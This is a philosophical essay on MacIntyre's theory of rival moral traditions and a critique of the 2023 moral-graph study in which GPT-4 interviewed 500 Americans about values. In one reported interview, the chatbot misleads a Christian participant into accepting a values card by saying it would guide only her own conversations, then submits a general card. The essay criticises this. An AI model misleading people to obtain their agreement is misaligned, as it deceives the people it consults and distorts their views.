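In MacIntyre's account, the Scots of the seventeenth century had a way of thinking about justice that combined Calvinist theology with Aristotle and Roman law, and they later lost it. The hero of his account is the judge Sir James Dalrymple of Stair, who argued in his *Institutions of the Law of Scotland* (1681) that property rights have limits. In the next century Francis Hutcheson, who taught moral philosophy at Glasgow, tried to justify the moral beliefs he had inherited by appealing to a moral sense, a natural feeling of approval for good actions. Hume kept the appeal to feeling but dropped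 most of the beliefs Hutcheson had used it to justify. MacIntyre calls this "Anglicising subversion", because he thinks Hume's philosophy expressed the outlook of England's ruling classes, who valued secure property and the exchange of benefits.

Rational argument was part of what undermined Hutcheson's theory. If approval is the basis of morality, then people who approve of different things will have different moralities, and in a trading society they may come to approve of secure property above nearly everything else. The theory could not rule this out, as Hume saw. Bernstein says MacIntyre is trying to show how a tradition can be subverted from within, which seems a fair description of what happened to Hutcheson.

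By MacIntyre's own test, though, Hume did not defeat the Scottish tradition. To do that, he would have had to solve its central problem by its own standards, and he gave up the problem, which for Stair was what justice God and human nature require. A follower of Stair could accept all of Hume's arguments against Hutcheson and conclude that Hutcheson should never have relied on feelings. The philosopher Thomas Reid did something somewhat like this when he answered Hume by appealing to principles of common sense. Scottish universities taught Reid's philosophy for decades. Hume never got a chair. Edinburgh turned him down in 1745, and Hutcheson was among those who advised against him.

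Hume lost in the universities, but his view of justice gained ground for reasons that had little to do with argument. The union of 1707 had closed the Scottish parliament and opened English markets to Scottish merchants. Ambitious Scots went to London and learned to write like Englishmen. A Glasgow tobacco merchant might well have thought that Hume understood property better than Stair did, but he would have reached that view through commerce rather than by working through a crisis in Calvinist jurisprudence.

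MacIntyre's account of when the Scottish tradition ended is also doubtful. In his London Review of Books review, Bernard Williams complains that MacIntyre leaves out the most important part of the story, because he spends many pages on Stair and Hume and then declines to discuss the Scottish Enlightenment further. MacIntyre says almost nothing about Adam Smith, who studied under Hutcheson and later held his chair. Smith's ethics went well beyond self-interest and commerce, though he is famous for defending markets. Williams thinks including him would have changed some of the story's lessons.

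If Smith counts as a member of Hutcheson's tradition, the Scots absorbed commercial society into their ethics, much as Aquinas absorbed Aristotle. If he doesn't, English ideas replaced the Scots' own. A historian's conclusion therefore depends on how they classify Smith, even though the facts about him are the same either way.

People disagreed at the time about whether the change was a gain, and they still do. Hume's friends thought he had cleared away superstition, while some ministers of the Scottish church wanted to expel him. Most philosophers now regard Hume as one of the greatest philosophers, but MacIntyre thinks he helped to ruin something valuable. The share of people on each side has changed over time, but neither side has gained a new argument that the other has to accept.

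### Confucians and Aristotelians on the virtues

Confucius and Aristotle both thought that ethics is mainly about becoming a good person, and both left lists of virtues. In a 1991 essay, *Incommensurability, Truth, and the Conversation between Confucians and Aristotelians about the Virtues*, MacIntyre argues that nobody is yet in a position to compare the lists and judge who did better.

Sim (2007), in *Categories and Commensurability in Confucius and Aristotle*, gives the example of a man who hands his neighbour a generous present with one hand and doesn't bow. A Confucian sees that he has neglected *li*, or ritual propriety, so the gift isn't truly generous and the man falls short of *ren*, the highest virtue, often translated as benevolence. On MacIntyre's view, an Aristotelian can't see this fault because he has no word for *li*. Likewise, an Aristotelian might notice that an act doesn't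 fit the proper order of the soul in a citizen of a city-state, but Confucians can't see this fault because they had no words for that kind of soul or state.

Silius (2013), in *Neo-Aristotelian Confucianism?*, quotes MacIntyre's essay at length. MacIntyre allows that Aristotelians and Confucians can agree about what they are discussing, such as how a person should give, but they describe it in terms that exclude each other. One could describe it more neutrally, but only "at so bare a level of characterization" that the description would fit far too many rival theories. An Aristotelian who rejects Confucianism by Aristotelian standards must therefore admit that no rational encounter has taken place and that he has found out only that Confucius was not an Aristotelian. MacIntyre admits that he had described the contrast from an Aristotelian point of view in the essay's opening pages.

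The claim that the faults are invisible seems too strong. Aristotle says that a generous person gives to the right people, at the right time and in the right way, and an Aristotelian who saw the neighbour's face fall could work out that the way was wrong. People can also sometimes think about things they have no word for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* reports an argument by Erin Cline that the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, shows a concern with justice even though it has no word for it. The Aristotelian can learn about the bow quickly, but he will need much longer to find a reason to believe that leaving it out makes a gift ungenerous and not just a bit rude.

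Often the two sides agree that something matters and disagree only about how much. Most people think that children owe their parents gratitude. In the *Analects*, Confucius's student Cengzi, who is close to death, asks his own students to look at his hands and feet. He has kept his body whole all his life because it was a gift from his parents, and only now can he be sure of having done his duty. An Aristotelian father would probably be pleased to have such a son, but he might think it odd for a grown man to worry about a scar for his mother's sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many important moral differences are differences of emphasis like this. It adds that even someone who has belonged to both communities, and fully understands both, may be unable to decide between them.

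Yu Jiyuan, who has written a book comparing Confucius with Aristotle, finds MacIntyre's position confused and fears that it would rule out such books. Silius thinks this misreads MacIntyre, who denies only that there is neutral ground and describes how the two sides could come to understand and criticise each other. On MacIntyre's account, an Aristotelian would have to learn to tell the history of Confucianism as a Confucian would, judging its successes and failures by Confucian standards, and would have to state his own view in the form that is easiest to defeat. Bryan Van Norden looks instead for "thin" descriptions of ethics that commit neither side to very much, but Silius doubts that these are truly neutral.

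David Hall and Roger Ames object that MacIntyre compares theories to find out which is true, although he knows that Confucian morality depends little on theories. This is a serious difficulty for his method. A Confucian teacher may care less about defending a claim than about whether his students bow at the right moment and mean it. If so, judging the two traditions by their claims already means judging them on Aristotelian terms.

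MacIntyre later argued that Confucians are in a crisis of their own, in an essay for the 2004 volume *Confucian Ethics*, which was reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He points out that the Confucian view of human nature was often at odds with the hierarchical societies in which Confucians lived, and says that modern Confucians have not properly debated what their encounter with modernity means for them. He also expects them to lead a double life, because citizens of a modern state need individual rights of a kind they could not justify within a Confucian community.

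In the same volume, Henry Rosemont, a defender of Confucianism, uses MacIntyre's method to reach the opposite result. MacIntyre, a Thomist, found a crisis among the Confucians, but Rosemont argues that modern liberalism fails by its own standards and that Confucians can explain why. Each may be right, but MacIntyre's test requires the people with the problem to accept the diagnosis, and on the whole they haven't. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer says that Confucians have debated modernity more than MacIntyre realises, and that he and Rosemont both treat traditions as too separate.

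David Wong's essay in the volume comes closer to describing a gain that both sides could recognise. He argues that Confucians should accept a right to free speech because it is good for the community, without relying on liberal ideas about the individual. A Confucian could accept this as an improvement by Confucian standards, and a liberal would welcome the result. But Wong's argument borrows from Western communitarians, and some Confucians may feel that it quietly assumes its conclusion.

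Neither the Confucian nor the Aristotelian tradition has defeated the other so far. China abolished its Confucian civil service examinations in 1905 after a series of military defeats, but that was not a victory for Aristotelian ethics.

### MacIntyre as a historian

Williams calls MacIntyre learned and interesting, but also "extremely and idiosyncratically selective". He thinks MacIntyre makes the past look more coherent than it was and the present less so, which would make almost any story of decline look convincing.

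*Tradition and Reason in the History of Ethics* (1989) raises doubts about MacIntyre's Greek chapters too. MacIntyre claims that Aristotle used the word *pleonexia* to condemn simply wanting more than one has. Translators usually take it to mean wanting more than one's share, and MacIntyre treats this as a sign that modern people can't see what Aristotle was condemning. The article replies that the word always involves a comparison with somebody else, and that MacIntyre cites no passage where it has his meaning. If so, the usual translation is correct, and MacIntyre loses one of his examples of meaning lost in translation. The article also refers readers to a review by Julia Annas, who discusses his treatment of the Scots and questions his whole conception of a tradition.

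Quinn is kinder, but he gives MacIntyre less support than it may seem. He says that the three stories in the 1988 book illustrate its themes well, but he declines to judge whether they are accurate, partly because he doesn't consider himself competent to. A story can illustrate a theory well without being evidence for it.

MacIntyre can't answer his critics by pointing to neutral facts, because he doesn't believe there are any. According to Lutz, MacIntyre holds that every statement of fact depends on a larger story about its subject, and that people tell such stories with the resources of their own tradition. MacIntyre is a Thomist, and in his story Aquinas succeeds and Hume does damage. That doesn't make the story false, but a follower of Hume could tell the same events as the Scots' slow escape from their clergy. MacIntyre's theory gives her no reason to prefer his version until her own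 runs into problems.

The cases still show that people can change their minds across traditions for good reasons. One clear example is enough, and it would be an Aristotelian whom Aquinas convinced about the beginning of the world. He would have needed only Aristotle's own account of proof. Even a reader who distrusts everything MacIntyre says about Hume can accept this.

These cases can't show how often one tradition defeats or absorbs another, because MacIntyre chose traditions with long histories and many able defenders, and mostly ones that led to his own view or threatened it. MacIntyre himself thinks that such defeats are uncommon, and Quinn sees no sign that the followers of Aristotle and Kant will settle their differences in the foreseeable future.

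There is even less reason to think that a crowd could detect such a gain in a few minutes. In his later work MacIntyre turned from whole traditions to single lives. One was that of Vasily Grossman, who began as an obedient Soviet novelist and became a witness against Soviet tyranny. Grossman recognised his own mistake, so this kind of learning doesn't always take generations. But according to Lutz, MacIntyre adds that many people with apparently the same education and moral upbringing never learned to judge as Grossman did. Similarly, Aquinas spent most of his adult life working out what Augustine and Aristotle could learn from each other, and the theologians who condemned some of his conclusions had read most of the same books.

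## The 2023 trial in which 500 Americans judged which values were wiser

Aquinas's colleagues had years to work out whether he had improved on Augustine. The raters who built the first moral graph had about fifteen minutes. In 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute, with a grant from OpenAI, paid 500 Americans to describe a value and then judge whether people who had moved from one value to another had become wiser. It published its first results that October, and Klingefjord and colleagues gave a fuller account the next year. (Lowe, one of the three researchers, worked at OpenAI for most of the project.)

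### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

The Institute found its participants through Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. It matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Religion wasn't one of the criteria, so the sample may have had too many or too few Baptists, Muslims or atheists.

Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The third asks which weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The researchers chose these questions because they expected Americans to disagree about them.

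GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. It usually began by asking what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices. If that didn't work, it could ask what good a rule was meant to protect, ask for a story from the participant's life, or ask about someone the participant admired. When it had enough material, it produced a values card, and 97% of participants reached this stage.

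Before the participant saw the card, the software compared it with the cards already in a shared pool. If GPT-4 judged that an earlier card expressed the same value, the participant saw the earlier card instead and said how well it fitted. Otherwise, the software added the new card to the pool.

Participants next looked at six cards, some of which came from the other two questions, and picked the ones that would be wise for their own question. They picked cards from other questions 38.3% of the time and cards written for their own question 38.2% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations. The similar rates may also mean that many cards are fairly general, since a card about helping people think clearly suits a question about abortion as well as one about rioters. The software had also already selected cards that resembled the participant's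 own value, so cards that obviously didn't fit were less likely to appear.

Finally, each participant read three of GPT-4's stories about people who had moved between values, and said whether each person had become wiser. The software chose the stories closest in theme to the participant's own value. This partly answers the worry that people who never cared about discipline would vote on whether to give it up. A mother whose card was about discipline would probably have read a story about discipline, but a mother whose card was about curiosity might have read it too, and the published results don't separate the two groups' votes.

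The majority rule for edges comes from the 2024 paper. In October 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute had described a stricter rule, which dropped an edge if a substantial minority of raters thought it should point the other way, or if answers were spread too evenly over the four options. Raters could answer that the person had become wiser, that the person had become less wise, that the two values were separate concerns, or that they were unsure.

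### Eighty-five values and a hundred edges

The finished graph had 85 values and 100 edges. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the edges of its one small cycle when they looked for winners, and they left out unresolved conflicts about 4% of the time. The October report has different figures, with 71 possible edges that had enough votes and two that the Institute dropped because raters disagreed about the direction. The researchers must have changed the data or their counting method before they wrote the paper.

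Each edge is based on few votes. Five hundred people reading three stories each could give at most 1,500 answers. Even if all of those answers had counted toward the 100 edges, each edge would have averaged 15 answers, and eight people would have been a majority.

Still, this survey about abortion apparently didn't split along party lines, though many people would have expected it to. Republicans endorsed their cards even more strongly than Democrats did. But the Institute searched the data for cases where Republicans and Democrats agreed on a third value, and it would be surprising to find none among 500 people. To know whether the two parties tend to converge, we would need to know how often people who start with different values end up agreeing.

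Klingefjord and colleagues also claim that the graph can find expert values without anyone deciding in advance who the experts are. In 60 conversations where a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more votes came in, it rose in the PageRank ranking, though it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

That is encouraging for PageRank, but it concerns a single value that came up in 22% of those conversations, or about 13 of the 60. The conversations produced 20 different values in all. People who have faced the same decision may have learned quite different things from it, and the researchers followed only the most common lesson.

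Participants liked the process. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. They also rated the process more highly than two comparison groups of 300 people rated Pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's statements. These results are stronger evidence that people enjoy being consulted this way than that their answers are wise.

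### What 89% of the participants agreed to

The trial's best-known figure is 89%, but the researchers have described it in several ways.

According to the paper's main text, each participant saw their own value beside two of its neighbours in the finished graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. When asked whether their value's position was fair, 89% of participants agreed that it was.

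In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues write that they asked people with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the winning value over their own, and that in 89% of cases these people did. The appendix refers back to the passage about fair positions, so this is probably a rewording of the same result rather than the result of a separate question. *Full-Stack Alignment* words it differently again, saying that 89% agreed that both the process and the output were fair.

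These claims differ. A woman who comes third in a baking competition can call the result fair if she accepts how the judges reached it, even if she still prefers her own cake. She would have to change her mind about the cakes to endorse the winner.

The answers to the question in the main text, about whether participants thought their values had a fair place, are good evidence that they accepted the procedure but only weak evidence that the verdict was close to neutral. It would be stronger evidence of neutrality if people who started with other values had come to endorse the winning one. The answers also include those of people whose own value was already near the top, who had nothing to concede.

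The difference also affects the use of PageRank. Using PageRank to pass Alice's vote for Betty's value on to Carla's assumes that Alice would accept Betty's judgment. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption seems to hold for at least one step, citing the fairness question as evidence. But Alice may think her own value is fairly placed without accepting anyone's judgment that another value is wiser.

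Nobody in the trial had talked to a chatbot that followed the moral graph. The Institute says satisfaction will probably fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

### A card called "Religious Adherence"

Klingefjord and colleagues published one interview in full, and it shows more clearly than any of the percentages how a moral tradition can get lost. GPT-4 rated the participant's first answer the most ideological of all the answers to the abortion question. She wanted ChatGPT to tell the girl considering an abortion to do what Jesus would want. She wrote that life is sacred to God, that the baby has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder.

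The chatbot asked for a personal story, but she gave another argument instead, that God's commandment against killing makes no exception for babies. When it asked again, she described a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She was scared and hadn't fully considered the consequences of her actions. Now she tries to think of how others would feel, and she turns to the Bible when she doesn't know what to do.

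GPT-4 turned this into a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. The card lists feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit those beliefs, situations where the beliefs guide a decision, and the consequences of not keeping to them.

She said that this was exactly right, as long as the person was a Christian. She explained that Jesus is the only way to the Father, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to keep to their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her values and would not guide conversations with all users. She still refused, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false God. The chatbot then asked her to think only about ChatGPT's conversations with *her*. She accepted the card on those terms, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot submitted the card,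 which doesn't mention Christians.

The chatbot misled her. It had begun by asking how ChatGPT should answer other people's questions, and the Meaning Alignment Institute wanted a single model for everyone. Nobody was building a private ChatGPT for her, so she agreed to a use of the card that nobody intended. In August 2023, before the trial, the Institute had warned about this kind of problem, which it called "leading the witness". It worried that a chatbot might inspire people with cards that don't represent their true position.

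In the part of the graph on religion, raters then preferred another card, "Faith-anchored Personal Growth", to hers. Under that card, ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience.

On MacIntyre's account of traditions, the interview turned a claim to truth into a preference. She had said that Christianity is true and other religions are false, and had given this as a reason for what ChatGPT should do. The card describes her only as wanting people to keep to their religion, whichever it is, but she doesn't want that. It would have ChatGPT do for a Buddhist exactly what she said was wrong, so it isn't even a weaker version of her belief. The winning card is further still from what she said, since it gives a large role to the believer's conscience and she had given that role to the Bible. These changes may look like gains in wisdom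 if religion is for helping people grow, but they look like losses if it is for obeying God.

Klingefjord and colleagues describe the same case as a success, because the chatbot traced the participant's slogans to what she cares about when she makes a decision. They call her card a substantial reduction in ideology and the winning card a further one. Their view has some merit. A frightened girl would probably get more help from a woman who remembers being frightened than from a commandment, and the participant told that story only because the chatbot kept asking. A chatbot that refused to discuss the Bible with a Christian who relies on it would also be a poor adviser.

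But hardly any of the story is on the card. She said she pays attention to how others would feel and to the full outcome of what she does, and the card mentions neither, except for the consequences of not keeping to one's religion. So it is a poor record of her value even by the researchers' own definition. Their reading also can't explain the end of the conversation. When she refused to encourage Buddhists, she had noticed what the card implied and was objecting to it, not repeating a slogan. The researchers should want participants to do this. MacIntyre's reading fits that part better.

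Each edge in the moral graph has a context, so the researchers could have limited her card to conversations with Christians. That would have kept the instruction she accepted but still left out her reason for it, and she would presumably have objected to the matching card for Muslims.

This was one of about 500 interviews, and the researchers picked it because it started from an extreme answer. Most participants may never have disagreed with their chatbot. But a survey asking people whether they feel well represented is a poor way to find out how often this happens, because a participant who believes what the chatbot told her may be satisfied.

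### Where a tradition can enter

A tradition can affect the graph before anyone votes, starting with the definition of a value. In its August 2023 post, the Institute says that "bad values" such as white supremacy aren't values at all. The chatbot looks for a motive behind them that other people can relate to, such as protecting one's community. Few people will object to that example, but GPT-4 also has to choose which other convictions to treat this way, and its choices may be those a secular American would make.

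The Institute also admits, in a footnote to its October report, that some rules aren't based on an underlying value. In those cases, the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person. Suppose a man avoids pork only because God forbade it. If the chatbot keeps asking him what he pays attention to, he may eventually mention his grandmother's kitchen. He will then get a card about family, which he may like.

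*Full-Stack Alignment* defends this kind of definition by arguing that a theory can restrict what counts as a value without saying which values people should hold, much as grammar restricts sentences without telling people what to say. For instance, a theory might exclude getting rich, because people mostly want money for the sake of something else. The comparison with grammar is good, but it also shows what is wrong with the cards. English grammar lets people say that there is one God, or several, or none. The Christian participant tried three times to say that her value applied only to the true religion, but the card left this out.

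GPT-4 scored participants' first answers for ideology, using a prompt that defines an answer as ideological if it repeats political slogans, makes strong judgments about the lives of others, or aims to persuade the reader. But participants were saying how to advise a girl about an abortion, which is hard to do without judging somebody else's life. A participant who says that the choice is the girl's alone is also making a judgment, though it won't sound like one to people who agree. Aquinas thought that correcting a sinner could be an act of charity, so a conscientious Thomist's answer would be scored as ideological.

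These scores didn't determine which cards went into the graph. The researchers used them to argue that participants with ideological first answers felt just as well represented as everyone else. That finding still has some value because the participants themselves reported how well represented they felt. The claim that the winning values are less ideological is weaker. If judging other people's lives counts as a mark of ideology, any process that turns such judgments into descriptions of oneself will seem to reduce ideology, whatever else it removes.

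A tradition can also disappear when GPT-4 merges cards. It should merge two cards only if people following either one would pay attention to exactly the same things, and if the people who wrote them would regard any remaining difference as an oversight. The software finds candidates by comparing the lists on the cards, ignoring the titles. A Quaker and a Stoic might both sit quietly before a hard decision, the Quaker to wait for God's guidance and the Stoic to calm his passions. If both list moments of stillness, they may end up with one card, worded by whichever of them took the survey first.

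Merging a Quaker's card with a Stoic's would do no harm in most conversations, since both would want a chatbot to suggest a pause, but it would matter if the user asked what to listen for. Every vote for the merged card would also look like agreement between the two, although they agree only about sitting still. The researchers checked the merged cards with participants, and 95% said theirs represented them well, so crude mistakes were probably rare.

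GPT-4 also chooses the pairs of values for its stories. It groups values that might be wiser or less wise versions of each other, and the published steps include no option for reporting that a pair has no shared good behind it. It might well have identified closeness to God as the good behind both "Religious Adherence" and "Faith-anchored Personal Growth". The Christian participant could agree that closeness to God is good and still think that people owe God obedience whether or not it brings them closer. But if a story's narrator says that he only ever wanted closeness and has now found it, a rater can hardly deny that he has done well.

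Raters could still say no, as they did about curiosity and family environment, so they didn't approve whatever GPT-4 wrote. But a story is hard to reject when the narrator is happy with the change and is the only person who can say what he wanted.

The votes themselves also depend on which traditions the raters come from, but that would be true of any survey.

### Stories that run one way

A transition argument requires a move to be more convincing than its reverse. The researchers could have tested this by showing half of the raters a story about moving from discipline to curiosity, and the other half an equally well-written story about moving from curiosity to discipline.

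Klingefjord and colleagues describe no such test. GPT-4 writes a story that leads from one value to the other, and raters judge that story. The October report mentions two "bidirectional" edges that the Institute dropped. GPT-4 may sometimes have written stories in both directions, or the software may have treated an answer of "less wise" as a vote for the opposite move. Neither would be a proper comparison, because a rater who answers "less wise" has to resist a story designed to make the change look good, and a reversed story would make the opposite change look good.

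This makes the graph's coherence less impressive. A cycle can appear only if raters accept a series of moves that leads back to the start. If GPT-4 nearly always proposed moves in the same general direction, raters could have accepted all of them without producing a cycle, and the graph would be coherent mainly because GPT-4 was consistent.

The edges that the Meaning Alignment Institute chose to describe seem to run towards thinking for oneself. Besides preferring curiosity to discipline, raters thought it wiser to help a confused person engage with the confusion than to help them follow their intuition. They also thought finding a mentor or exploring the options was wiser than reading a list of viewpoints, and that helping people criticise the viewpoints for themselves was wiser still. MacIntyre, who compares moral learning to an apprenticeship, might not be surprised that modern Americans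 rank criticism above mentors, but he would hardly accept that this shows criticism is wiser.

Thinking for oneself may be wiser in these situations. But raters might also have accepted the moves because Americans admire independence, or because GPT-4 writes better stories about it. If they had read the reversed stories and mostly rejected them, we could at least rule out the last explanation.

### After the trial

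Klingefjord and colleagues used an all-American sample because they couldn't afford a wider one. They say it remains to be seen how well the interviews would work in very different cultures, such as those of Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. They add that the best value for a person may not be the best one for a chatbot, since people might want different things from a human therapist and an artificial one.

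*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* suggests reducing any bias from GPT-4 in the stories by replacing its inventions with real changes that participants describe in their interviews. This would be an improvement, and it would probably make the graph less tidy. The Christian participant's change of mind about abortion could have been one of the stories, and raters might have disagreed about it much more than they did about astronomy.

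In October 2023 the Institute hoped to build a larger moral graph, with 100 questions instead of three and participants from around the world. It estimated it would need $50,000 to pay the participants and run the language model. The 2024 paper reported that the researchers were already training a model on a new, larger graph and would soon know whether people preferred talking to it. In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal on the grants website Manifund, Klingefjord planned to train an openly available model within four to six months and pay workers to evaluate it. Manifund lists the project as complete, but his final report there contains no results. It says the money came from other sources and directs readers to the Institute's newsletter.

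The newsletter suggests that the Meaning Alignment Institute moved on to other work. In December 2024 it proposed "model integrity" as a goal for AI systems, comparing it to what one would want in a co-founder rather than an assistant. In June 2025 it described a new kind of economic intermediary for a world with very capable AI, and in July it announced its full-stack alignment programme. In February 2026 Klingefjord wrote about the new constitution for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. As of April 2026, the group doesn't seem to have published a moral graph from outside the United States, or an evaluation of a model trained on one.

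*Full-Stack Alignment*, which the group wrote with more than two dozen other researchers, suggests that moral graphs might go well beyond advising parents and guide AI systems that represent citizens, for example in negotiating limits on a large building project faster than human regulators could. But as of December 2025, the paper still lists as an open question whether the method can capture the values of larger and more diverse populations. It also describes the approach to values it recommends as "still mostly theoretical".

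The same paper retells the abortion interviews, saying that people who first answered "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" turned out, "upon reflection", to care about trusted mentors and about a person's own relationship with faith and conscience. That may be true of some of them. But the woman whose interview the researchers published concluded that the girl should read the Bible, after reflecting for longer than most survey participants have to.

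## What agreement among raters can and cannot prove

A researcher can change a moral graph by recruiting different raters, even if nobody changes their mind. In an invented example, 100 people vote on whether a move from one value to another is a gain in wisdom. Some belong to moral tradition A, where 80% of raters accept the move, and the rest to tradition B, where 20% do. With 70 raters from A and 30 from B, 62 people accept the move (56 from A and 6 from B), so the edge goes into the graph. With 30 from A and 70 from B, 38 people accept it (24 from A and 14 from B), so the edge is left out.

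Now suppose that 60% of each group accepts some other upgrade. The result is then the same whoever takes part.

| Invented upgrade | As who accept | Bs who accept | 70 As and 30 Bs | 30 As and 70 Bs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides the groups | 80% | 20% | 62%, edge | 38%, no edge |
| Doesn't divide them | 60% | 60% | 60%, edge | 60%, edge |

The mix of raters decides the result only when most of one group accepts an upgrade from one value to another and most of the other group doesn't. Matching the sample to the national population doesn't help, because the result then depends on how many members of each group live in the country. If enough people from the group that doesn't accept the upgrade immigrated, the new value would no longer count as wiser.

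The finished graph would not show the split. Klingefjord and colleagues expect irreconcilable conflicts to appear as cycles, but a 62% majority produces one ordinary arrow. To notice the problem, a developer has to know which group each rater belongs to, count the groups separately, and have a lot of raters. If 18 of 30 B raters (60%) accept an upgrade, the share among all Bs could easily be anywhere from about 42% to 78%. In the 2023 trial, the average edge had at most 15 votes from all raters combined.

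### Three ways to reach 60%

The upgrade that 60% of each group accepts looks much safer. But the votes don't prove that the move is a gain by some standard both traditions share, because they would look the same in at least two other situations.

Suppose the move is from valuing discipline to valuing curiosity. If As and Bs share a standard, they might all think that children are well brought up when they keep learning after they leave home. In each group, 60% of raters believe that encouraging curiosity is the better way to achieve this, and the other 40% accept the standard but disagree about whether curiosity works better.

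The As and Bs might instead happen to reach the same verdict by different standards. The As might prefer curiosity because it makes children happy, and the Bs because they believe God made the world worth studying. They may then disagree about other cases. If the boy becomes curious about poker, the As may still approve, but the Bs probably won't.

Or both groups may have got their answer from the same source. They may have watched the same films, in which strict fathers are always wrong, or just read the same story about a man who is delighted to have given up discipline. Their agreement would then be weak evidence about the values, because the two groups' judgments wouldn't be independent.

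Klingefjord and colleagues' raters all read stories by GPT-4, an American model. Stories by a model from another country might still reflect US values. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) finds that US values persist in Chinese language models.

People can reach the same answer by different standards. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected judgments from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants picked the values that bore on a question, ranked them, and then wrote an answer. A participant from Singapore and another from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared most about whether information is accurate and can be checked, while the Chinese participant cared about harm to society and public order. They would probably disagree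 about whether to hold a company responsible for a true report that starts a riot.

### Asking for reasons and reversing the story

To tell these explanations apart, a developer could first ask raters for their reasons. If As and Bs give different reasons for the same vote, they are probably using different standards. If they give the same reasons, they may share a standard or have learned them from the same films.

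Yao and colleagues tested whether stated reasons carry information that answers alone don't. A language model judged 95.3% of answers consistent with the participant's ranked values, and 84.5% when the researchers swapped the top two values. So the order of the values matters somewhat, but most answers fit the wrong order too. Participants also ranked their values first and were instructed to write an answer guided by them, so some consistency was to be expected. The result doesn't show that people who vote first and explain later give their actual reasons.

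People may not know all their reasons for a judgment. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that a person who holds many values may not think of them all when making a single judgment, especially when nobody holds them to account or asks them to think hard. Most online surveys do neither. A rater who gives one reason for preferring curiosity may have three others, and might have given one of those on a different day.

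Votes can also depend on things that have little to do with values. Yao and colleagues examined people's explanations for preferring one chatbot answer to another in conversations about values or controversial topics. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 17.4% mentioned how well the answer read. These figures don't carry over directly to a moral graph, because its raters compare values rather than chatbot answers, but a rater could easily vote for the better-written story.

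Reverse stories would test this. If 60% of each group also accept a move from curiosity to discipline, the storyteller has produced the agreement. If only 15% do, the wording probably didn't produce it, though both groups might still have learned the same prejudice against discipline from their culture.

That last possibility is the hardest to test. A developer could look for Bs who have had little contact with the dominant culture, such as grandparents who speak only their own language. If 80% of the grandparents reject the move and 80% of their grandchildren accept it, the grandchildren have probably learned to accept it from outside. But this wouldn't show that they are wrong, since the elders in MacIntyre's kind of story also had good reasons to learn from outsiders. We would need to know whether the grandchildren could explain the change to their grandparents in terms the grandparents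 accept, and survey designers don't usually ask them to try.

### Judges who know both sides

The best person to explain it may be someone who knows both traditions from the inside, which MacIntyre compares to having a second first language. John Stuart Mill gave such people special authority in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He wanted to show that some pleasures are better in kind, not just greater in amount, so he proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, and not just because they feel they ought to, it is the better pleasure. Mill discounted a pig's disagreement with Socrates because the pig knows only its own side of the question.

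This is a sensible way to compare two cheeses, because tasting the second doesn't usually change what a person wants from cheese, but learning a moral tradition does change what a person wants from life. A woman who has lived both as a believer and as an atheist has to compare the two lives by some standard, and she learned her standards while living them. If she now believes that a good life means obeying God, she won't give much weight to having enjoyed her earlier life more.

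People who know both traditions also come to opposite conclusions. MacIntyre spent years as a Marxist before he became a Thomist. Laidlaw (2016) recounts that when MacIntyre joined the Catholic Church in his fifties, he declared that he could no longer count himself a Marxist, but added that this was also a way to remain "faithful to Marxism". He thus described his move much as it would appear in a moral graph, as one that kept what mattered in the old view. The English philosopher Anthony Kenny trained in Rome and became a Catholic priest, but he later left the priesthood, became an agnostic, and wrote a book arguing that Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence fail.

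Mill realised that some people who know both pleasures choose the lower one, but he thought they had usually lost their capacity for the higher one through neglect or unsuitable company. A Thomist could say this about Kenny, and an agnostic could say something similar about MacIntyre. When qualified judges disagree, Mill accepts the majority's verdict, but that verdict again depends on who is in the sample. People change their religion when they marry, emigrate or want a government job, so a majority of converts may show only which conversions were convenient.

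A developer would learn more by counting the converts in each direction separately. Suppose most people who went from A to B reject the upgrade that 80% of As and 20% of Bs accept, while most who went from B to A accept it. Then the converts are probably just siding with their new tradition. If most converts in both directions accept it, loyalty to their new tradition can't explain their votes, and the result would be much better evidence than the original 62%.

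A stubborn B could still object that everyone who has lived among As has been influenced by them. He would be right, and no judge could satisfy him, because only someone who has lived among As can fully understand them.

Judges fluent in both traditions may be more useful for checking how a tradition's values and reasons are represented. Converts in both directions could agree that a card about wise mentors leaves out a priest's authority, even if they disagree about whether a priest has any. They could also tell a developer whether the reasons given by members of tradition B come from that tradition's own texts or from television.

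### When a neutral verdict may be enough

A developer may feel that this asks too much. He needs guidance for a chatbot that people with different ideas of wisdom can accept, not proof that curiosity is wiser than discipline. A neutral verdict might be enough for that, or even just a neutral procedure.

John Rawls gave the best-known defence of this kind of reply, though he was writing about states. He thought that people who are free to think for themselves will keep holding different, reasonable beliefs about how to live, but that they can agree on principles for a limited subject, such as the basic institutions they share, each for their own reasons. For example, a Baptist may support freedom of worship because he believes God doesn't want forced prayers, and an atheist may support it because he doesn't want to pray. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus.

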